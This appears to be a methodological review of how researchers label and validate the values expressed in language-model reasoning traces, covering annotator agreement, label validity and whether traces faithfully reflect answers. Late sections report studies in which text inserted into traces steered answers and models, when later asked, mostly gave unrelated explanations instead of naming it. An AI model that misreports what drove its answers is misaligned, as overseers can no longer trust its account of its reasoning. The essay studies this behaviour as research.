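An annotator who ignored the text and gave every theory 20 points would score 0.90 on this step, above the study's average of 0.859. One who gave all the points to the model's two leading theories would score lower. The even split does worse on steps where one theory dominates, but the top theory gets more than 40 points on only 19.2% of steps. The researchers don't compare the average with an even split where they report it, though they use that baseline elsewhere to test how well they can predict the scores from a model's internal activity. Without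 that comparison, the cosine doesn't show that people and the model recognised the same theories. The correlation would be more informative, as would a kappa for whether they chose the same leading theory.

The three annotators also judged whether switches from one leading theory to another were logically justified, and said yes in 94.4% of 90 judgements. These covered only about 50 different switches, because all three judged the same 20 and each judged ten more. Fan Huang and colleagues treat this result as human support for the labels. However, the model annotator also judged switches, and apparently rejected nearly all of them. Its average score for how well traces justify their switches was between 0.185 and 0.191 for the three models tested, but this includes traces with no switch, which make up 16.4% to 17.8% of the total and automatically scored 1. Without them, the average falls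 to between 0.01 and 0.03. The researchers conclude from the low scores that most switches lack explicit justification, which is hard to reconcile with their human annotators' judgements.

People and the model also rated the coherence of whole traces differently. The annotators' average ratings out of 100 were 81.2 for traces that kept one leading theory, 81.3 for traces that switched and came back, and 81.2 for traces that switched often. On the 36 traces where a fair comparison was possible, the model's averages, in the same order, were 92.0, 64.7 and 60.4. The annotators didn't agree well with one another either. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical ratings, was 0.395 out of 1.

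Readers may not notice when reasoning shifts from duty to consequences, or may not think the shift makes a trace less coherent. The annotators may also have used the scale carelessly, since 35 of their 90 ratings were exactly 80. The researchers say they can't tell which explanation is right.

### Easier and harder judgements

Two studies of moral dilemmas give a better idea of how much agreement to expect. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) had three people answer several questions about each of 100 everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a teacher has seen a colleague who is a close friend bullying students. The annotators said which option was better for the friend and, separately, which the teacher should choose. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people assess 100 reasoning traces and 100 free-form verdicts on the Reddit conflicts described earlier.

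| What the annotators judged | Study | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which option is better for the person described | Shafiei and colleagues | 94–98% | 0.92 |
| Whether a trace checks its own conclusion | van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 94.9% | 0.90 |
| Whether that check is strong or weak | van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 89.5% | 0.77 |
| Whether a verdict blames the narrator (two options) | van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 88.7% | 0.76 |
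| Whether a person's description is good, bad or neutral | Shafiei and colleagues | 83–89% | 0.71 |
| Whom a verdict blames (five options) | van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 66.1% | 0.57 |
| What to do, after reading the consequences | Shafiei and colleagues | 66–69% | 0.36 |
| What to do, before reading the consequences | Shafiei and colleagues | 65–68% | 0.32 |

(For the rows with a range, the raw figures compare pairs of annotators and the kappa covers all three.)

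Annotators agreed almost perfectly about who would benefit from a choice, but only slightly more than chance about what to do. Reading the consequences barely increased their agreement about what to do. Shafiei and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the moral ambiguity of the dilemmas, which seems right, since the same people had little trouble with the other questions.

An annotator labelling a reasoning step only has to recognise the value it invokes, not decide what to do. Someone who thinks loyalty is a poor excuse for silence can still see that a step appeals to loyalty. A kappa of 0.35 for value labels would therefore more likely reflect vague categories or careless work than moral disagreement. But labelling values takes more interpretation than labelling who benefits, and there are usually more than two values to choose from, so a kappa of 0.92 between people labelling blind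 would be surprising.

The two rows about blame show how much agreement depends on the number of categories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that disagreements clustered between neighbouring categories, such as blaming only the narrator and blaming everyone. Merging the five categories into two raised kappa from 0.57 to 0.76, even though chance agreement, calculated from the published figures, also rose from about 21% to 53%. The researchers had deliberately included many ambiguous verdicts in this sample, so agreement on typical ones was probably higher. Merging value labels that annotators often confuse can also raise kappa, but it loses the distinction between those values.

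Agreement between people is also a useful standard for judging a model annotator. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two people labelling traces reached a kappa of 0.90 on whether a trace checks its conclusion and 0.77 on the quality of the check. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with some of the human-labelled examples, reached 0.75 and 0.66 against the human labels. The model was useful but less reliable than a second person, and its scores are slightly inflated if the comparison included the examples in its prompt. Fang and colleagues can't make this comparison for value labels, because they had only one person check them.

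### When disagreement isn't a mistake

Guerdan and colleagues showed that merging several ratings of a toxic comment into one "correct" label can hide that more than one rating was reasonable. The same can happen with values. Suppose a trace about the friend and his offensive jokes contains the step "Don't embarrass him in front of his grandparents." One annotator labels it as kindness to the friend. Another, perhaps because of how their own family treats older relatives, labels it as respect for the grandparents. If a third annotator agrees with the first, a majority vote would record only kindness, even though the second reading may also be reasonable.

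When two annotators label a step differently, researchers can learn more about why by asking annotators to mark every label they would accept, as well as the one they think fits best. If each accepts the other's choice, the step invokes two values or the categories overlap. If neither does, they have read the step differently or one has made a mistake. Having them relabel some steps a few weeks later helps to distinguish a mistake from a different reading, since people seldom repeat a careless mistake but usually keep the same interpretation.

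The pattern of disagreements can also suggest their cause. If one annotator chooses privacy wherever another chooses respect, the definitions probably need a clearer boundary. If the disagreements follow no pattern, inattention is more likely. Researchers need a table showing which labels annotators confuse with which, because a single agreement figure can't show these patterns.

Fang and colleagues sensibly used disagreements between annotators to find overlapping definitions. But their procedure treated every disagreement as a flaw in the wording and required each reasoning step to fit exactly one category. If a step invokes two values, sharpening the boundary between them improves agreement only by making annotators leave out the same value, so the profile of values becomes less complete.

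It is often better to keep annotators' disagreement in the data than to resolve it. If two of three annotators label a reasoning step as kindness and one labels it as respect, the step can count as two thirds kindness and one third respect in the value profile. Researchers can also repeat the comparison with each annotator's labels separately. Fang and colleagues already had three models that could apply their label set, but used only Qwen's labels to measure drift. If Claude's labels also showed more drift for disability than for age, that finding would no longer depend on one model's labels. Both models could still make the same mistake, so researchers would also need a smaller set of blind human labels.

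The choice of human annotators limits which disagreements can appear. Three graduate students with similar training may agree on a reading that people from another culture or generation would reject. High agreement within such a group shows that its members can apply the labels consistently, but not that other readers would apply them the same way.

### How label errors affect comparisons

Some label errors matter little when researchers compare two conditions. If an annotator always labels privacy as "respect", a rise in appeals to privacy will still show up, but under the wrong name. Other errors can hide a difference or create one.

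Two rates describe how well an annotator detects a particular value. *Sensitivity* is the share of steps invoking the value that get its label, and *specificity* is the share of the other steps that don't. The measured share of steps with the value is then:

measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Suppose an annotator has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 for appeals to safety. A model invokes safety in 30% of its steps normally and in 40% when the user mentions a disability. The annotator finds 31% and 38%, so a true difference of ten points looks like seven. When the error rates are the same in both conditions, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here.

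Now suppose that the model invokes safety in 30% of its steps in both conditions, but that the mention of a disability makes the annotator more likely to see safety where there is none. Its specificity drops to 0.8 in that condition. The measured shares are exactly the same as before:

| Case | True share, question alone | True share, with the remark | Measured share, question alone | Measured share, with the remark |
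|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates, real change | 30% | 40% | 31% | 38% |
| Different error rates, no change | 30% | 30% | 31% | 38% |

Labelling more steps doesn't distinguish these cases, because it makes both measured shares more precise without removing the false difference of seven points. An overall accuracy figure doesn't help either, because it averages over conditions in which the annotator may make different mistakes. Such differences are a particular risk in the memory experiment, where traces may repeat the user's remark.

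Annotation errors especially distort estimates for rare values. If a model invokes safety in only 2% of its steps, an annotator with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 will report 11.4%, and about six in seven of those labels will be wrong. A value that seems to make up a tenth of a profile may therefore be rare in the traces.

Labelling errors affect drift measures in a similar way. Qwen changed its label on 8.7% of steps when it labelled them twice. If it labelled two identical three-step traces with the same settings, at least one label would differ about 24% of the time, assuming each step is equally likely to change. The average DTW distance between these traces could be as high as 0.09, compared with an average of 0.242 for Qwen3-4B before the training against drift. Comparing drift with the noise floor largely accounts for these random changes, but not for a change in how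 the annotator labels steps that contain a remark.

To detect that, researchers need blind human labels for steps from both conditions, which they can use to estimate the annotator's error rates in each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in specificity from 0.9 to 0.8, they need about 200 steps per condition that don't invoke the value, so the total sample has to be larger if the value is common. They should also remove the user's remark from the steps where possible, so that the human annotators can't tell which condition a step came from and don't react to the remark in the same way the model might.

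## Whether the labels capture values

Labels can be reliable and still measure how the text is laid out rather than which values it invokes. Suppose two annotators label a reasoning step "practical" whenever it contains the words "first" and "then". They will agree almost every time, but they will label "First apologise, then give her time to grieve" as practical and leave out "Buying it second-hand would save you money", although only the second gives a practical reason.

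Showing that a label measures the value in its name, which psychologists call *construct validity*, takes evidence other than agreement. Researchers can check four things:

| What to check | How it could fail for the question about the friend's offensive jokes |
|---|---|
| Coverage: the label set has a category for every value the traces invoke | A step appeals to honesty, and no category fits |
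| Meaning: the steps under a label invoke the value it names | The steps labelled "tradition" are really about politeness |
| Relation to other measures: the labels match a measure of the same value obtained another way | People who care most about safety find the "safety" steps no more appealing than other people do |
| Separation: the labels don't depend on topic, style or vocabulary | A step gets a new label because the model rewrote it as a list of instructions |

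### Which values the label set covers

Fang and colleagues label steps with eleven categories, grouped under four broader ones:

| Broad category | Narrower categories |
|---|---|
| Social | Cultural respect and tradition; social equity and justice |
| Practical | Efficiency and resource optimisation; professional advancement |
| Protective | Security and stability; protection of people and environment; ethical responsibility |
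| Personal | Artistic expression and appreciation; emotional depth and authentic connection; spiritual fulfilment and meaning; pleasure and enjoyment |

The eleven labels are adapted from *Values in the Wild* but omit its second-largest broad group, epistemic values. They also omit "professional and technical excellence" and "critical thinking", which Anthropic gives as examples of the narrower groups. *Values in the Wild* mentions moral identity and personal growth as parts of its personal group, but neither has its own label.

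Dropping epistemic values is partly reasonable, because many of them are task values, such as logical coherence. But honesty often counts for or against an option. One published question asks whether to tell friends you're staying in the country two more days, when you have already said goodbye and the news would mean another emotional farewell. According to the note on why the question qualified, it weighs honesty against emotional impact. None of the eleven categories is named for honesty. An annotator might choose "Ethical responsibility", which mostly covers professional conduct, or "Emotional depth and authentic connection", because honesty is a kind of authenticity. The second choice could put both sides of the dilemma under the same label.

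The list may once have had an epistemic category. All four broad definitions exclude judgements about whether a claim is true, and this exclusion has little purpose unless another category covers those judgements. The researchers may have removed that category late or left it out of the appendix by mistake. If the annotator did have it, the coverage is better than it looks.

Some of the questions also call for few values, such as one about choosing a Wi-Fi router for a home with more than six devices and another about what percentage of a person would be robotic if every body part were replaced. Saffron Huang and colleagues point out that subjective judgements in software development often reflect preferences rather than deeper values, and choosing a router seems similar. Most steps in a trace about routers should be unmapped. If they get value labels instead, the annotator is probably stretching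 the categories.

Making the categories mutually exclusive creates a less obvious gap. Each broad definition lists things that a step must not contain. An invented example is this step about relatives who want to hold a premature baby: "Everyone in your family traditionally holds a new baby, but he was born early and could catch flu." The reference to illness rules out the social category, and the reference to tradition rules out the protective one. The practical and personal definitions also exclude it. Read literally, the definitions leave this step without a label, even though it weighs two values against each other. Such steps are especially informative about a model's priorities. An annotator model probably ignores the strict wording and picks whichever category seems closest, but then the label depends on something other than the definitions.

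### What the labels mean

Under the rewritten definition, a practical step must prescribe at least two concrete actions. It must also include a sequence word such as "first" or "then", a time limit, or a list of resources such as named tools or quantities. The definition lists suitable verbs, including "configure", "submit" and "assemble". "First compare three quotes, then book the cheapest roofer by Friday" qualifies. "Waiting until spring would be cheaper" gives a clearer practical reason but doesn't qualify, because it prescribes no sequence of actions.

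The broad practical category may therefore detect instructions rather than practical values. This would be a problem for measuring drift. A remark about the user could lead the model to give more step-by-step advice for the same reasons as before, and the change in labels would look like a change in values.

The two narrower practical categories complicate this because their descriptions still read like summaries of values. One covers efficiency, financial prudence and time management. The sentence about waiting until spring fits that description but not the broad definition above it. The annotator has to choose a broad category and a narrower one together, so it must ignore either the definition or the description, and the labels don't show which.

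The label set therefore covers only part of the largest group of values in Claude's conversations and omits the second largest. This probably matters less for personal dilemmas, because many of Claude's conversations are about ordinary work.

"Cultural respect and tradition" has the opposite problem of covering too much. In the example about suggesting that a man with thinning hair shave his head, the model's second step recommends a private and respectful setting where he won't feel judged. Qwen labelled this "Cultural respect and tradition", although no culture or tradition is involved. The list of categories explains why. The step belongs in the broad social category, which covers respect between people, but that category has only two narrower options. The other option is about equality and access to healthcare or education, while the description of "Cultural respect and tradition" mentions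 social etiquette.

Tact, privacy and politeness probably all get this label for the same reason. That would also explain why it covered every step of the first trace about the neighbour's adopted children. "Consideration for others" might be a better name for the category, which could still be useful as long as nobody reports a rise in it as growing respect for tradition.

The boundary between the two social categories also looks unreliable. When the user mentioned having a distinctive nose, the third step of the hair example became advice to make the suggestion politely, by focusing on personal style and confidence. Qwen labelled this step "Social equity and justice". The step doesn't mention equality or fairness, and the two steps before it, which also recommend respect and gentleness, kept the label "Cultural respect and tradition". Fang and colleagues present the new label as partial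 drift. The model did change its answer, now suggesting praise for the man's "unique features", but a move from tradition to justice describes that change poorly.

The researcher who approved 95 of Qwen's 100 labels may have accepted many like these. Researchers could test meaning better by hiding the category names and definitions, showing people 20 steps that share a label, and asking them to describe what the steps have in common. If most people answered "being considerate", the researchers would know what the category contains.

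### The test with reworded definitions

When Fang and colleagues replaced their definitions with supposedly equivalent ones, the annotator models kept 80% to 89% of their labels. This would be good evidence that the models respond to what the definitions mean, but all four alternatives printed in the appendix mean something else:

| Broad category | Definition used for labelling | "Equivalent" definition |
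|---|---|---|
| Social | Conduct between people, cultural practices and fairness between groups | Advice that depends on things outside the user's control, such as how someone reacts |
| Practical | Two or more concrete actions with an order, a time limit or listed resources | A binding verdict about what is right or wrong, without any "if" or "when" |
| Protective | Preventing harm and responding to danger | A duty to protect one specific person, such as "your son James", that includes reassuring or apologising to them |
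| Personal | Feelings, pleasure, meaning and other inner experience | Developing one's skills and readiness in stages |

Anyone who followed the right-hand column would label many steps differently. One of its examples of a practical value is a statement that keeping people away from a vulnerable infant is ethically justified. That statement is clearly protective under the original definitions.

Yet the models' agreement with their own labels was only 2.0 to 3.6 points lower than when they used the same definitions twice. If the models did receive the definitions in the right-hand column, they can hardly have used them.

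The models might have relied instead on the category names or on the descriptions of the eleven narrower categories. The researchers write that they reworded all the definitions, but the appendix includes alternatives only for the four broad categories, so the narrower descriptions may have stayed the same.

Both explanations conflict with another of the paper's results. When the researchers rewrote the original definitions to remove overlaps, agreement between Qwen and Claude rose by 45.6 points, so at least one of the models must have changed its label on at least 45.6% of steps. In the test with "equivalent" definitions, Qwen changed 11.4% of its labels and Claude 16.1%, a total of only 27.5%. The rewrite meant to preserve the core meaning of the categories therefore changed more labels than the one that replaced that meaning. This makes little sense if the models ignore definitions, although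 the comparison would be unfair if the original list also had more categories, such as the epistemic ones.

More likely, the appendix prints the wrong text. The supposed equivalents contain headings such as "Distinctively DEF2 examples", and "def1" and "def2" are the researchers' names for two overlapping definitions in a prompt that asks a language model to separate them. The text therefore looks like output from that process rather than a paraphrase. Its examples also closely match questions in the published set, including whether hosts owe more attention than guests, why teachers can't show their shoulders, and whether a roofer may raise a quote twice. A model would naturally produce such examples if asked to separate two categories by studying disputed steps, but wouldn't need them to paraphrase a definition.

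If this is a misprint, the models may have passed a reasonable test whose wording nobody outside the project can see. If it isn't, the test is evidence against the definitions. The dataset published with the project contains the questions but no traces, labels or definitions, so it doesn't show whether this is a misprint.

Two easy changes to the experiment would distinguish the explanations. Researchers could replace the names with neutral ones such as "Category A" and keep the definitions, including those of the narrower categories. Labels that depend on the definitions would stay the same. They could also keep the names but swap the definitions, giving "Protective values" the definition of personal values and vice versa. An annotator that relies on the definitions would then move a step about the risk of flu from "Protective values" to "Personal values", while one that relies on the names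 would not.

### Comparing labels with people's measured values

None of these tests compares the labels with another measure of values. When psychologists write new questions for a values questionnaire, they usually give people both the new questions and an established questionnaire, and check whether the answers correlate as the theory predicts.

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to text written by a language model. Its 104 questions came from conversations with chatbots, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five different responses to each question, 520 in all. An average of 46 people rated how similar each response was to their own thoughts, on a six-point scale. They also filled in a 21-item questionnaire that measures Schwartz's ten values.

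People rated how similar each response was to their own thinking, and the researchers linked a response to a value if these ratings correlated with people's scores for that value. A response counts as expressing security, for example, if people who care a lot about security tend to find it similar to their own thinking and others don't, so nobody has to judge which value the text contains.

Han and colleagues also tried this on samples from two existing datasets labeled by people or models, ValueNet and Value FULCRA. Only 5% of the ValueNet items and 10% of the Value FULCRA items matched their original labels. They conclude that the remaining labels probably reflect the annotators' biases and stereotypes.

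This conclusion is too strong, because a text can invoke a value without appealing more to people who hold that value. Almost everyone would agree with "Don't humiliate your friend", including people who score low on benevolence. The ratings would barely vary, so they couldn't correlate strongly with anything, but the sentence still invokes kindness. The method measures who agrees with a text, whereas a value label records the reason the text gives. The low match rates do show that labels are a poor guide to who will agree.

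The samples were also small for this purpose. The researchers write that they chose 46 people per response to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. The usual formula requires about 85 people for that, and 46 people give a chance only slightly better than half. The study would therefore miss many real links, and some of the links it detected would be accidental. Among the 5,200 possible links between 520 responses and ten values, the researchers found 549 that were statistically significant and stronger than 0.3 in either direction. With 46 people per response, chance alone could produce up to about 220.

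The method would work better for checking whole categories than individual reasoning steps. Several of Fang and colleagues' categories have rough counterparts among Schwartz's values, such as "Security and stability" (security), "Pleasure and enjoyment" (hedonism) and "Professional advancement" (achievement). If the labels are valid, people who score high on security should on average find steps labelled "Security and stability" closer to their own thinking than other people do. "Cultural respect and tradition" would be especially interesting to test. If those steps appealed to people who score high on benevolence but not to those who score high on tradition, the category would indeed be about consideration for others.

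Such a study is feasible. Ten steps from each of the eleven categories, with 85 ratings per step, would take 9,350 ratings. Participants in *Value Portrait* rated about 35 responses each, and at that rate the study would need about 270 people. However, categories such as "Efficiency and resource optimisation" have no obvious counterpart in Schwartz's list and would need a different questionnaire.

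### Changing the wording or the value

To find out whether labels follow values or wording, researchers can edit a step so that only one of the two changes. Here is an original step about the friend and his jokes, with three edited versions:

| Version | Step | Value invoked | Should the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Talk to him in private, because a public argument would humiliate him. | His dignity | – |
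| New layout, same value | First wait until the others have left, then talk to him, because a public argument would humiliate him. | His dignity | No |
| Misleading word, same value | Talk to him in private, because it's a safe bet that a public argument would humiliate him. | His dignity | No |
| Similar wording, new value | Talk to him in private, because a public argument would get him beaten up. | His physical safety | Yes |

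With the label set used by Fang and colleagues, the first three versions should probably be labeled "Cultural respect and tradition", which covers etiquette, and the last "Protection of people and environment". If the annotator labels the second version as practical, it is responding to the words "first" and "then". If it labels the third as protective, it is responding to the word "safe". If it gives all four the same label, that label may reflect only their shared recommendation of a private talk.

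One set of sentences proves little, so researchers would need a few hundred sets, based on real steps from many questions. They should compare the results with simple repetition, since Qwen changes its label on 8.7% of steps when it labels the same text again. If it changed 9% of labels after edits that kept the value, the wording would have almost no effect. If it changed 30%, wording would affect at least a fifth of its labels, and a similar share of the drift between two conditions could come from style alone. Edits that replace the value are equally important, because an annotator that gave every step the same label would score perfectly on the edits that keep it.

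The hard part is changing only the value. "Get him beaten up" is blunter than "humiliate him", so the tone changes too. Several people should therefore confirm, without seeing any labels, which value each version invokes. Asking a language model to write the versions doesn't ensure that they invoke the intended values. When Han and colleagues had GPT-4o write responses that each expressed a particular value, only 11.25% matched the intended value on their measure. Flaws in the measure may partly explain the low figure, but it is still a good reason to check the versions.

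A separate test is needed to check how much the labels depend on the question's topic. The values Claude expresses vary heavily with what people ask it to do. Saffron Huang and colleagues found that transparency was the most stable of its values across tasks, yet the standard deviation of its frequency was still 1.23 times the average. This variation is partly expected, because different tasks call for different values. But an annotator could get many labels right by guessing from the topic, for example by calling every step about a newborn protective. To test for this, researchers could give the annotator only the question and ask it to predict the labels. If its predictions were nearly as good as labels based on the steps, the profile would mostly describe the questions.

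This problem affects drift less, because the question stays the same in both conditions. But the topic of the remark can still affect the labels. "I use a wheelchair" may bring words about health and the body into the trace, and the definition of protective values lists both health and bodily harm. Disability was usually among the attributes with the most drift. A useful follow-up would check how much of that drift consists of steps that became protective, and whether those steps give a new reason or only mention the wheelchair.

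### If the labels measure something else

Even if the labels turn out to measure tone or layout, the remarks about the user in the memory experiment still changed the text of the reasoning in some consistent way that a fixed set of labels could detect. Qwen usually gives the same step the same label, and the remarks changed the label sequences more than repeated runs did. An auditor could therefore use the labels to choose which traces to read.

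Describing the change does depend on valid labels. Fang and colleagues can say that a remark about the user's looks altered the reasoning about the neighbour's children, but not yet that it moved the model from cultural respect to emotional connection, because a change in how the steps were phrased could have produced the same labels. To describe the change properly, researchers would have to compare how often each label appears with and without the remark, then read the steps behind the labels whose share changes most.

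## Whether the written values guide the answer

A model advises the user to talk privately to the friend who makes offensive jokes, and one step of its trace reads "A public argument would humiliate him." Someone could draw three conclusions from this, and each needs different evidence:

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The trace invokes the friend's dignity | A valid label for the step |
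| The friend's dignity influenced the advice | An experiment in which the advice changes when that reason is missing |
| The model values people's dignity | The same influence across many kinds of question, including ones where respecting someone's dignity has a cost |

Value labels show only that the trace invokes a value, such as dignity. Whether dignity influenced the advice is a question of *faithfulness*, which is how far a trace reflects what produced the answer. An unfaithful trace can include a value that made no difference or leave out one that did. A value that influenced the advice may still not be the model's own. If the user writes "I'd hate to humiliate him", the model may give weight to the friend's dignity only because the user does.

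### Comparing reasoning with advice

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested whether a model's advice matches its stated values. Their framework, VALDI, contains 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for guidance. For each scenario, they asked a model whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. They then had it reply to the user twice, once directly and once after writing four reasoning steps. Two other models labelled the values in the text. Their labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of about 0.62, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 between two people.

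The researchers measured how well each reply matched the model's stated values with a macro-F1 score. This is the average of three F1 scores, one each for "encourage", "neutral" and "discourage". They ran all four models on the same 500 scenarios:

| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
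| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning lowered the match between replies and stated values for every model except Gemini. The differences were statistically significant but small. On the full set, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.451 to 0.422. If moving one value from "neutral" to "encourage" counts as one step, its direct replies were on average 3.4 steps from its stated values, and its replies after reasoning were 3.6.

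The low scores overall are harder to interpret. A model has to rate all ten values, but a reply of ordinary length can't discuss all ten, and any value that the model would encourage but doesn't mention counts as a mismatch. The score can also be low for a value that the model almost always encourages. Rakshit and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o doesn't reliably preserve benevolence, because it often endorsed this value but scored close to random on it. Suppose a model encourages benevolence in 95% of its ratings and 95% of its replies, is neutral in 4% of each and discourages it in 1%, and that the exceptions in the ratings are unrelated to those in the replies. Ratings and replies would then agree 90% of the time, yet the macro-F1 would be only 0.33.

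The more relevant comparison is between the reasoning and the reply. *Survival* is how often a value in the reasoning also appears in the reply, and *suppression* is how often it doesn't. *Emergence* is how often a value missing from the reasoning appears in the reply. Suppose security appears in the reasoning for 60 of 100 scenarios, and in the replies for 45 of those 60 and 4 of the other 40. Survival is then 75%, suppression 25% and emergence 10%.

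GPT-4o often left stimulation, power and achievement out of its replies after invoking them in its reasoning, but it kept security and universalism more often. Leaving a value out doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning was insincere. A model might weigh the user's status against someone's safety, give safety priority, and sensibly leave status out of the reply. Even when a value appears in both the reasoning and the reply, the reasoning may not have influenced the reply, because the question could have prompted the value in both places.

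Kasat compared the moral justifications 13 models gave with the choices they made, using more than 600 responses to six classic dilemmas. In one, a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. Language models sorted the justifications into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% for people.

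Justifications and choices were fairly strongly associated overall, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to give justifications from the two highest stages for choices that Kasat considers typical of stages 3 and 4. Kasat calls this mismatch "moral decoupling" and treats it as a logical inconsistency.

This interpretation is doubtful because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. Someone might refuse to steal the drug because the law forbids it or because another patient has an equal right to it. These reasons belong to different stages but support the same choice, so the choice itself has no stage that the justification could contradict.

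VALDI shows that asking a model to reason changes its replies, but not which values in the reasoning, if any, caused the change. Neither study removed a value from the reasoning to see whether the reply would change.

### When the answer settles

If a model has settled on its advice before it mentions the friend's dignity, mentioning it can't have changed the advice. Researchers can check for this by stopping the reasoning trace after each step and making the model answer immediately.

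*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracked how answers changed during reasoning on multiple-choice and numerical questions, search queries and the choice of a software tool. Qwen3-4B's answer changed during the reasoning for only 32% of queries. The model wrote another 760 tokens on average after its answer had stopped changing.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the step where a model's confidence rises most. This step often came after 13% to 23% of the trace for Gemma 4, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The tasks were maths, logic and science questions with correct answers. The researchers dropped every question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and kept only traces in which reasoning clearly helped. Their results therefore show when confidence rises most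 in traces where reasoning helps, but not how often reasoning helps.

They also tested the steps on either side of this point by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's maths traces. When they changed 20% of the numbers in the earlier part, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they changed the later part. When they changed 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. The researchers conclude that the later steps have little or no influence, but changing half the numbers in those steps changed the answer in 28% of cases, which suggests some influence. The comparison also favours their conclusion, because they cut off the trace after the earlier part when they changed it, so the model had no later steps in which to detect the errors.

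These studies used tasks with correct answers, but the method doesn't need them because it only compares a model's answers with one another. In the example of the friend and his jokes, researchers could make the model choose after each reasoning step between confronting him in public, talking to him privately and letting the jokes pass. They could then report separate value profiles for the steps before and after the choice stops changing. The two profiles might well differ, since models in the self-driving car study gave more consequentialist reasons after a decision than before it.

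Even if the model's choice settles early in the trace, the values it writes about later may still have influenced that choice. The friend's dignity may have affected the choice while the model was processing the question, before the trace mentioned it. Stopping the trace early measures only the effect of the written step.

### Inserting text into the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, added text to reasoning traces to test whether the traces influence answers. They used 50 questions with no single correct answer, each with one item that models nearly always included. For "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century," that item was Einstein.

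The researchers then started the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave that item out. The instruction came with either an extreme reason (Einstein is human, and the model hates humans) or a plausible one (propagandists have misused his name). They collected 45,000 answers from three models and measured how often the expected item still appeared:

| Model | Nothing inserted | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
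|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

Text in the trace can evidently have a large effect on the answer. But the inserted text contained an instruction as well as a reason, and the instruction may have caused most of the effect. Qwen3-235B left out Einstein and the other expected items about equally often whether the reason was hatred of humanity or a concern about propaganda. To test the influence of a value, researchers should insert only the reason, such as "A public argument would humiliate him", and let the model generate the rest.

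Even then, the result would show only that the model responds to a value someone else inserted, not that the values it writes unprompted have the same effect.

The researchers also asked the models why the item was missing. After an extreme reason, the models mentioned the inserted text in only 1.0% to 17.9% of cases and usually gave an unrelated explanation. After a plausible reason, they mentioned it in 14.2% to 70.9% of cases. These rates may be too low, because the number of follow-up questions equals the number of answers with inserted text, including those that still contained the item. DeepSeek-R1 left out the item in 56.4% of cases with a plausible reason. If it mentioned the inserted text only in those cases, its rate among them would be 63% instead of the reported 35.3%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1% to 7%, so the main finding holds. Asking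 a model afterwards which values guided its answer is therefore less reliable than running an experiment.

### Replacing a value and continuing

To test a value that the model did write unprompted, researchers can remove the step and let the model continue without it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a method for this with maths problems. For each sentence in a trace, they:

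1. kept everything before the sentence and had the model continue 100 times, writing something new in its place
2. kept the sentence as well and had the model continue 100 times
3. discarded the continuations from the first set whose new sentence meant much the same as the original
4. compared how often each final answer occurred in the two sets

The experiment used ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Stopping the trace early had suggested that calculations were the most important sentences, but replacing sentences suggested that the most important were those that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking. Once a model has chosen a plan, the calculation may be almost inevitable, so replacing it makes little difference.

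They compared the answers using *KL divergence*, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here *P* is the distribution without the original sentence and *Q* the distribution with it:

KL = sum over all answers of *P*(answer) × ln(*P*(answer) ÷ *Q*(answer))

The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so with two changes the method also works for questions that have none. Someone has to sort the free-form advice into a few options, and the third stage has to discard replacements that invoke the same *value* as the original sentence, even if their wording is very different. For example, "Take him aside so he doesn't lose face" is worded differently from the original but still appeals to the friend's dignity.

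Suppose researchers replace the step about humiliating the friend and collect 100 usable continuations for each condition. These numbers are invented:

| Advice | With the step | Without the step |
|---|---|---|
| Confront him in front of the group | 5 | 25 |
| Talk to him privately | 80 | 55 |
| Let it pass | 15 | 20 |

The KL divergence is:

0.25 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.05) + 0.55 × ln(0.55 ÷ 0.80) + 0.20 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 0.25

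Two sets of 100 answers drawn from the same distribution would differ by about 0.02 on average, so this effect is much larger than the noise. The table is more informative than the single figure because it shows that the step shifts the advice toward a private talk, mostly away from a public confrontation. As a control, researchers could replace the step with a paraphrase that appeals to the same value, which should barely change the advice.

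The result also depends on what replaces the step. If most replacements appeal to friendship, the experiment compares dignity with friendship and doesn't show what happens when the model considers neither. Researchers could report separate results for replacements that invoke another value and those that invoke none.

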